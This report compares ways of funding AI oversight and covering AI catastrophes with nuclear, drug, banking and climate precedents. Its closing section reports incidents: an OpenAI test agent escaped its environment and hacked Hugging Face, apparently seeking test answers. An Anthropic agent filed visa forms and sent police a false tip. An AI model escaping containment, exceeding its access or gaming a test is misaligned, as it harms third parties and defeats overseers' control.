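Companies pay the NRC by the hour for licence reviews, inspections and special projects. The standard rate is $337, which the NRC gets by dividing $788.9 million of salaries, support and overhead by the 2.34 million hours its staff expect to spend directly on its programmes. Applicants for advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for certain work, because Congress removed overhead from their rate. A review that took 20,000 hours would cost $6.7 million at the standard rate and $3.1 million at the lower one. Taxpayers are covering $19.4 million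 of overhead this year because of the discount.

Annual fees cover the costs that hourly fees do not. Each of the 95 operating reactors owes $5.554 million, plus $325,000 towards regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning.

An owner cannot move its reactor to another regulator, and the NRC would lose little if a reactor closed, because the other owners would make up the difference. If five of the 95 reactors closed and the NRC still needed the same total, each reactor's annual fee would rise from $5.55 million to $5.86 million. When Palisades in Michigan returned to operating status, it reduced every other reactor's share.

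This protection is limited because Congress told the NRC to keep the annual fee per reactor below its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, as far as practicable. That ceiling is now $6.54 million. If the number of reactors fell to 80 and the NRC had the same costs to recover, the fee would reach the ceiling, and the NRC would then need to cut spending or ask for more public money.

Reactor owners can put more pressure on the NRC through Congress, which sets its budget. An extra $10 million of inspections would add about $105,000 to each reactor's annual fee, so owners have a reason to oppose the increase. If general revenue paid for the inspections, no single taxpayer would notice the cost. Fees also do not fully protect the agency from disputes in Washington. For example, the NRC expected to bill for less work in 2026 partly because of a government shutdown.

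### The new caps on hourly fees

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can charge for a review. The 2026 rule introduced the caps, and a later rule will set the deadlines. Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026) reports the agency as saying that the caps will help applicants budget, and that lower fees for prospective applicants will make it easier for new companies to enter the industry.

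The caps also change the NRC's incentives. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency can't bill the applicant for time spent on further questions. Under the present formula, other licensees would presumably pay for that time through their annual fees. They would have reason to complain, and NRC managers might want to finish the review even if safety questions remained.

But the pressure to work faster came from the president, who could also have set deadlines for a taxpayer-funded agency. So the fees don't explain every change that favours the industry.

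### Drug reviews with deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. In the 1980s companies and patients complained that reviews took too long. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications by a deadline, now generally ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review.

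A drug company cannot take its application to another American regulator, and it owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. The industry has more leverage every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers.

The deadlines may have made some approvals less safe. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Some of these drugs needed strong new warnings, and companies withdrew others from the market. The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter's team corrected them and still found an association.

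This does not prove that rushing caused the problems. Reviewers may take until the deadline because a drug is hard to judge, and such drugs may be riskier under any timetable. Faster reviews also help patients who would otherwise wait for a useful drug. The finding is better evidence about deadlines than about fees, but the FDA accepted the deadlines to get the fees.

### Banks that could choose their regulator

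The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) is a clearer example of how fees can give an industry a hold over its regulator. It supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, and relied on the fees they paid. A lender could switch regulators by changing its charter, and its fees would then go to the new regulator. Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved to the OTS in 2007.

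The OTS also depended heavily on a few large firms. Washington Mutual, the biggest thrift it regulated, supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. OTS examiners repeatedly found serious problems in the bank's mortgage lending, but the agency did not force it to fix them. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. In 2011, after Congress had voted to abolish the OTS, a Senate investigation concluded that the agency had been too deferential to the bank and drew attention to the fees the bank paid it.

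The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can spread a lost fee among the remaining reactor owners because they cannot switch to another regulator. If the Office of Thrift Supervision had tried this after losing a large thrift, the higher fees would have given other thrifts a reason to leave too. But a thrift that changed regulators still had to pay deposit insurance premiums, so it could not use those premiums to bargain for lighter supervision.

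Fees were probably only part of the problem at the OTS. The Federal Reserve does not depend on fees from the banks it supervises, yet it also failed to restrain risky mortgage lending before the crisis. Many regulators at the time had too much faith in the judgment of large lenders.

### New York's AI office

New York's charge on AI developers is closer to the NRC's fees than to the OTS's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Large developers must pay the full cost of administering the act, including overhead. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous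 year.

The money will fund the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Earlier versions of the bill did not include the charge, and neither does California's similar law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

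The Act says developers will pay "pro rata shares" but does not explain how the state should calculate them. In late November, The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reminded developers to plan for the payments but gave no amounts. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. If one left the state, the other four would pay $2.5 million each.

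A large developer would find it difficult to avoid the fee by leaving New York. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it pays its share, so moving its headquarters to Texas would not be enough. It would have to stop serving New York, which would probably cost far more than the fee. The ban also gives a developer a stronger reason to comply than the fines do. For example, the fine for failing to file the required disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day.

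DIGIT could still lose all of its payers at once if Congress overrode the RAISE Act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would override certain state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

New York has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If it came to depend on donations from AI companies, it would be easier to influence than DIGIT, because donors can stop giving at any time.

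### A standards body paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI models before their release. He wanted it to be able to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms.

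Hassabis expected most of the standards body's money to come from industry, because the body would need to hire top technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This is a serious argument for industry funding, since even an independent evaluator is of little use if it cannot afford to test a model properly.

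By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on such a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

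Without the government, the body would lack an important part of the FINRA model. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. An AI company could presumably leave a voluntary body and stop funding it. If the three founders shared the budget equally, one departure would cut the budget by a third. The body would then be under more financial pressure than Washington Mutual put on the OTS.

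INPO, the reactor owners' safety institute, also gets most of its money from members' dues, and it has been willing to criticise them. But the NRC can step in if an owner ignores INPO. The planned AI body would have no such regulator to back it up, and its founders have not said what it could do to a member that broke its standards.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the effort to create an AI standards body as a way for companies to coordinate and ensure they have enough time to develop AI safely, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Senator Bernie Sanders called instead for binding international rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

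People usually fear that a regulator will be too lenient. Gomez worries that a body funded by three large companies could also write strict rules that those companies can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but the risk is real. Charging members according to their size would make it cheaper for smaller companies to join but would not stop the biggest payers from writing the rules.

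### Evaluators that the labs pay

Anthropic's draft bill would rely on independent evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. According to CNA, Politico reported in October 2026 that the companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

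Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls payment by the labs a conflict of interest. The ban on tying payment to results partly addresses this objection, because a company could not promise a bonus for a favourable report. But the company could still hire a different evaluator next time. An evaluator with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and there are only about five frontier labs to work for. The severity of the conflict therefore depends largely on who chooses the evaluator.

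The bill's high threshold would make the evaluator's judgment more important. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Mother Jones, *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action*, 2026). An evaluator who wanted to keep a client might decide that a serious danger was not quite imminent.

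Anthropic calls the bill's proposals sensible. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had gone, though he considered it weaker than a rival House bill. A Massachusetts proposal would likewise make developers hire independent evaluators, in this case every four months. Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

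The government could avoid much of the conflict of interest by charging the labs and choosing the evaluators itself, or by testing with its own staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors.

But public testers would need enough money to keep up with the labs. The proposed framework that the institute was reviewing would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test a model before its release, but would let the developer release it if the centre missed the deadline. The FDA's deadlines may encourage hasty approvals, but a company cannot sell a drug just because the agency missed one. Under the AI framework, the industry could weaken its regulator by persuading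 Congress to keep the testing budget small.

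## Which AI risk funds have been proposed, and which precedent does each copy?

New York's charge on AI developers will pay for an office that oversees them. Other proposals would make developers pay for the damage AI might do. Each copies an older scheme, such as the federal cover for reactor accidents or the funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. They differ most in when they would collect the money, some before a disaster and others after it. Funds for displaced workers or public dividends are meant instead to spread the benefits of AI. *AI for America*, from Senator Kelly's office, proposes one such fund, the AI Horizon Fund, for job training and infrastructure.

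### Sending the bill afterwards

In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) proposed that states recover the public costs of AI from the companies that helped cause them. If cyberattacks increased and a state could trace some of them to advances in AI, the developers would pay part of what the state had spent on recovery. Large companies that adopted AI quickly could also owe money for the unemployment that followed. The state would collect only after the harm occurred and would presumably hold the money itself.

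Frazier models his proposal on Vermont's climate superfund law of May 2024. By his account, the law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases over about 20 years. They are strictly liable for a share of what climate change costs the state, including damage from events such as its 2023 floods. The law resembles Superfund's liability rules more than its taxes, because it bills particular companies for their past emissions.

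New York passed a similar law later in 2024, with a fixed total of $75 billion over 25 years. A company responsible for 5 percent of the covered emissions would have owed $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year.

Two federal judges have since struck down New York's law. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the federal Clean Air Act overrides it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted By CAA* (2026). She relied on a 2021 appeals court decision that rejected New York City's lawsuit against oil companies. The state argued that it was only recovering costs, not regulating emissions, but she thought the earlier decision had already ruled out that argument. A few weeks later, Judge P. Kevin Castel also found that the Clean Air Act overrides the law, and that the law interferes with foreign policy, according to Mother Jones' *Judges keep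 striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026).

These rulings directly affect only New York. Business groups sued Vermont in December 2024, and the case was still undecided in September 2026, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). The Supreme Court was due to hear a related case, over a Colorado county's claims against the oil company Suncor, on 5 October.

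Frazier had expected challenges over retroactive punishment and due process, but New York lost because its law conflicted with federal law. A state AI superfund would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, but Congress could pass an AI law that overrode the state's. That federal law might block the state even if federal officials did little to enforce it. In the New York case, Sannes held that the EPA's withdrawal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public made no difference, because the outcome depended on the statute Congress had written.

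Frazier concedes that tracing harm to AI is "a big assumption", but argues that only a handful of labs make the most advanced and popular models, so they probably contribute to any widespread harm. He also rejects the view that only people who misuse a model should pay, comparing developers to car makers that sell defective vehicles.

This narrows the list of payers but does not show how to divide the bill. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a state can work out each oil company's share from production records. AI has no equivalent unit. A lab with 100 million users might contribute less to cyberattacks than a smaller lab whose model has weak safeguards.

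### Fees based on expert surveys

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes collecting the money before a disaster. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, and the government would cover disasters too big for private insurers. Whether a run counts as large would depend on its effective compute, the number of computing operations adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.

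The precedent is the federal government's old promise to cover reactor accidents. Reactor owners paid a fee for it based on each plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee. Trout wants a fee that rises with the risk. A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the likelihood of each in a regular survey. If a training run had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $500 million.

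The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004 to reward honest answers when nobody can check them:

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within ten years.
2. Each expert also predicts how many of the others will give each answer.
3. The organisers pay the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted.

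Suppose the experts predict on average that 20 percent will answer yes, but 30 percent do. "Yes" is then 1.5 times as common as predicted and "no" only about 0.9 times as common, so those who answered yes earn more. (The actual formula uses logarithms of these ratios.)

Honesty is the best strategy because people who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do. An expert who believes the risk is high should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the experts predict on average, and one who believes it is low should expect the same of "no". This works only if the experts have no other reason to lie and expect most of the others to be honest.

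Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate of the risk would reduce their fees. Trout suggests either paying much more for honest answers or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The first could be expensive. If a false answer could cut a $500 million fee by 10 percent, the survey would have to pay the developer more than $50 million for an honest one. The second is cheaper, but a developer might then exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would also ensure that most respondents were independent experts and fine developers that colluded.

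The method rewards experts for answering sincerely, but they may all be mistaken, so the survey could still produce the wrong fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing, in which the government would add more money to projects that more developers supported. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave the whole $4 million. The scheme favours research that is useful to the whole industry but that no single developer has enough reason to fund.

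Spending the fees on research would avoid the hoarding seen in the nuclear waste fund, but it would leave no reserve for victims, so the government would have to find the money elsewhere after a disaster. Trout also suggests an expiry date as one way to stop the programme from outliving its usefulness. The repeated lapses of the oil spill tax show the danger of expiry dates.

Trout prefers fees to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that point to a risk of catastrophe. Trout doubts that judges and juries could estimate that risk well, and thinks developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their models safer.

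### Layers of insurance

For disasters that might be large but still insurable, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) borrows more directly from the Price-Anderson Act. Developers alone in the supply chain would be liable, and their liability would be strict but capped by law. They would also have to buy insurance, so private insurers or a mutual would collect premiums in advance.

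A cap could make developers less careful. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so a cap set well above its assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than now. He adds that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful.

His reply is sound but incomplete, because the amount of insurance matters more than the cap. If a developer had $20 billion in assets and $2 billion of insurance (roughly the minimum Trout later proposed), victims of a $200 billion disaster could collect at most $22 billion, even if the cap were $200 billion.

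Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers:

- compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers
- a pool run by the industry for recurring losses that are not catastrophic
- federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the rarest and largest losses.

Stetler cites Price-Anderson as a precedent, along with federal support for terrorism, crop and flood insurance. But the reactor owners' pool pays only after a very large accident, whereas Stetler's pool would cover ordinary losses and leave extreme ones to the government. The plan is therefore closer to terrorism insurance, which the government began to support when insurers withdrew because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

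*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard. Stetler's plan partly guards against moral hazard through eligibility criteria that could change over time. He expects these criteria to help turn safety practices into standards for insurance.

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also takes Price-Anderson as its model, but addresses uses such as medical tools and self-driving cars. All of these plans must define the event that triggers payment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A large release of radiation is easy to recognise, but it is harder to classify a cyberattack that a criminal carried out partly with an AI model. Trout suggests defining the event by the size of the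 loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, and whether it affected critical infrastructure.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damage, the other frontier developers should have to pay. They would pay nothing in advance. The proposal copies state guaranty funds, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

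Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $40 billion. Four rivals would owe the other $60 billion, in proportion to their estimated risk. If their shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, they would pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

Friedman compares the risk formula to the FDIC's and says that safer developers would owe less. But the inputs he suggests mostly measure size: computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models (the values that training adjusts) and revenue from AI. With these inputs, a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would still owe the same amount, so the formula would work more like a flat levy than like the FDIC's scorecard.

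The plan could also create moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals owe nothing until the responsible developer has paid everything it can. In the example, that developer would lose its whole $40 billion first, so it would have exactly as much to lose as it does under ordinary liability. The rule would have to stop developers from evading it by putting risky models in subsidiaries with few assets, as some coal and nuclear companies have done with their cleanup obligations.

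Friedman is not sure that exhaustion is the best rule for AI. A bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety breakthrough, and its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He therefore considers lower thresholds, such as a fixed sum. If rivals had to pay everything above $10 billion, the developer in the example would keep $30 billion but have much less reason to be careful. Friedman would limit this problem by treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer, or by denying it government grants and legal protections.

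He also argues that ordinary liability already has the same problem, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Moving that loss to rivals would give them a reason to monitor one another, and a law could exempt their safety agreements from antitrust rules. The incentive would be stronger than in the reactor pool, because even the smallest contributor in the example would bear 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent per reactor. But rivals can monitor one another only if they can see how each developer handles safety, and developers have commercial reasons to keep this secret.

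### A mutual owned by developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements that lawyers write, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

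The precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the reactor owners' mutual. Developers would pay premiums in advance and the mutual would hold the money.

Developers might never set up a mutual voluntarily. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the government should require them to buy insurance, and that the details of the requirement would determine whether it worked:

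| | Weak requirement | Trout's preferred requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including one that the developer owns | Only highly rated insurers that do not exist just to insure their parent company |

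Under the weak version, Trout expects the biggest companies to insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, which would do little to make them safer. Other developers would buy cheap policies from insurers that had made little effort to understand the risk.

The preferred version would require more cover than insurers want to sell. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Few would go much beyond $500 million. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to create a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they did not, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

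Setting the premiums would be the hardest problem. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers would struggle to estimate each AI company's risk. Trout replies that a government agency would struggle too, and that a mutual could at least borrow experts from its members. He also argues that premiums based on crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations, could still discourage developers from expanding too fast.

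Such a premium would have the same weakness as a flat levy, which undermines that last argument. Trout's better argument is that an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, even if it cannot calculate how much each one reduces the risk. Cyber insurers already do this when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

Members of a mutual might also be tempted to charge themselves too little. Trout would guard against this by requiring the mutual to keep a high financial rating. He is much more critical of national compensation funds, and cites the oil spill fund as insurance that pays victims but does nothing to reduce moral hazard.

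Trout, Koyejo and colleagues treat the mutual as one of four possible sources of cover for catastrophes, alongside shared liability, a government backstop and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens. The bonds guarantee that the money is available, as a cash bond does for a coal mine, but they are an expensive form of cover. They provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Investors would also need someone to assess the risk first, so the bonds would not solve the pricing problem.

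Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit from a law requiring developers to buy it. Trout wrote his 2024 papers as an independent researcher and says the company did not fund the 2025 one. The 2026 paper also has co-authors from insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout takes responsibility for all of its claims. Its optimism about what insurers can achieve therefore deserves some caution, although evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks gives it some support.

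### A bill that could support a fund

Friedman's plan and Trout's insurance schemes would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make liability much easier to establish, because victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The law would apply to harms such as the deaths of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, and only to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These thresholds would help settle what counts as an AI catastrophe.

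The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, mentions neither a fund nor a duty to buy insurance in its summary of the bill. If several developers had contributed to the same model, the bill would let victims collect the full amount from any of them, as the government can under Superfund. Apart from that, the bill would leave the judgment-proof problem in place. A legislature that adopted it could add one of the arrangements below.

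| Proposal | Who pays, and on what basis | When they pay | Who holds the money | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's AI Superfund | Developers and large users of AI, by their share of public costs | After the harm | Presumably the state | Vermont's climate superfund law |
| Trout's risk-priced fee | Developers, by the surveyed risk of each training run | Before a disaster | The government, which spends it on safety research | Federal indemnity for reactors |
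| Trout's capped liability | Developers, through compulsory insurance | Before a disaster | Private insurers or a mutual | Price-Anderson Act |
| Stetler's three tiers | Developers, through insurance and a pool, with federal support | Before a disaster, for the private insurance | Insurers and the pool | Price-Anderson Act and terrorism insurance |
| Friedman's shared liability | Rival developers, by a risk formula | After a developer cannot pay | The developers, until they owe it | State guaranty funds, with a formula like the FDIC's |
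| Trout, Kvist and Dattani's mutual | Developers, through premiums | Before a disaster | The mutual | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited |

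## Where do the precedents fail for an AI catastrophe?

Most proposals for AI risk funds copy schemes that spread the cost of an accident over many payers. Those accidents usually did damage that could be at least partly repaired. An AI catastrophe could leave only a few payers, all in trouble at once, and do damage that no payment could undo. Many AI disasters would be smaller, though, and the older schemes suit those better.

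### A handful of payers

The reactor pool is large because owners promise up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors. If six frontier developers each paid that amount, they would raise only $948 million. Each would have to pay about $2.7 billion to match the $16.3 billion available for a reactor accident.

The biggest developers could probably afford that. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is eight times the total for a reactor accident. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so it can't treat the cash as spare.

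The possible size of the loss is a bigger problem than the number of payers. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. If the damage instead came to $16 trillion, one estimate of what the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States, each of the six developers would owe about $2.7 trillion. That is almost twice the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking for its stock market launch in November 2026.

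Collecting the money in advance would not solve this. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that pace. A 1 percent levy on that revenue would raise about $1.1 billion a year:

| Sum to raise | Share for each of six developers | Time for the 1 percent levy to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion, as for a reactor accident | $2.7 billion | 15 years |
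| $100 billion | $16.7 billion | 93 years |
| $16 trillion | $2.7 trillion | Nearly 15,000 years |

Anthropic's revenue figure is firmer than OpenAI's. Anthropic's $16.96 billion comes from an amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's $10 billion comes from one unnamed person, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The total also leaves out rivals such as Google, whose AI income is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

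Developers' revenue is growing fast, so the table probably overstates the waiting times. If their combined revenue reached $1 trillion a year, the levy would raise $16.3 billion in less than two years, but raising $16 trillion would still take 1,600 years.

No hazard levy has had to cover the worst imaginable case. The reactor pool could not cover a Fukushima-sized loss, but it could pay for a smaller accident in full. An AI fund could not raise enough to pay for every possible loss, but that does not rule out a fund with a stated limit.

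### When every payer is in trouble

A pool can cover one member's failure only if most of the others are financially healthy. The coal industry's decline slowly left most of its companies in financial trouble, but an AI disaster could do the same to AI companies in a few weeks.

Developers use similar training methods, so a flaw that makes one model dangerous may be present in others. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers, so a defect at one of them could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

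A disaster could also ruin developers that had nothing to do with it. If the government suspended every similar model, they would all lose revenue while still owing money for computing. Investors might also withdraw their money. Valuations can fall sharply even without a disaster. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. That $500 billion drop is about 30 times what the nuclear industry could pay for an accident.

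The developers also do business with one another. Anthropic's spending commitments include arrangements with Google, another frontier model developer. If Anthropic caused a disaster and went bankrupt, Google could lose a major customer while having to compensate the victims under a shared-liability scheme.

Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars in lost economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover and the economy slowed. They don't claim this is likely. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some industry figures consider the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

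A government can avoid much of this problem by collecting cash early and keeping it outside the AI industry. If six developers each paid in $2.7 billion and a trustee held the money in Treasury securities, a crash in AI shares would not shrink the fund. Catastrophe bonds offer similar protection. But both methods tie up money for a disaster that may never come, so neither is likely to provide hundreds of billions of dollars. A promise to pay later, like the one reactor owners make, is cheaper but much less reliable for AI.

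### The first break-ins

A fund that pays for AI damage has to establish whose model caused a loss and how large the loss was. Several incidents in 2026 offer some early evidence.

In July OpenAI was testing whether its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could find and exploit software flaws. One agent escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believed the agent had targeted the site as a possible source of answers to the test. The only customer content it reached was five datasets.

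This attack was easier to trace than most AI harm would be, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and later published an account of what happened. If a criminal had used the same model, the developer could have blamed the criminal. The attack also relied on two flaws in Hugging Face's software, so even here a court might have to decide how much of the cost Hugging Face should bear.

The cost is harder to estimate. California sued two OpenAI entities in November and wants each to pay $2,500 for every violation it can prove. Together they would owe $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted, or $88 million if it counted every recorded action in the Hugging Face attack. Neither sum would measure the damage. California also wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking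 again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a nonprofit sought such orders in September, when it sued over the same attack. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit meritless, and no court has tested California's allegations.

Insurers that relied on public reports would also have undercounted the incidents. California says OpenAI had made only 27 public by the time of the lawsuit, although it had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

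Anthropic was slow to report incidents too. In October it disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026), the company did not tell the governments involved until months afterwards, apparently because it had only just found the incidents in its logs. The harm was trivial, since nobody processed the applications and the police tip was flagged as spam.

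The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose all known incidents immediately and help repair any damage. If the companies comply, insurers will have a better idea of how often agents escape, but they will learn much less about how often an escape leads to a catastrophe.

### What would a levy count?

A levy on oil or electricity can be charged on a standard unit, such as a barrel or a kilowatt-hour, but AI has no comparable unit. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure expenses were about 4.3 times as high. A fixed-rate levy on either would have risen by the same multiple, and nobody knows which would have matched the change in danger more closely.

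Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the danger from models that a company doesn't sell. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards. A levy on sales, or on each model released to the public, wouldn't have applied to that model.

A levy on the computing used for training could cover internal models, but it would fall mostly on the largest ones. Anthropic described the agent behind the visa forms and the police tip as a "non-frontier research agent", so smaller models can also get out of control. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing, which would lower the levy without lowering the risk. Trout's idea of adjusting for algorithmic efficiency would help, but officials would have to measure that efficiency.

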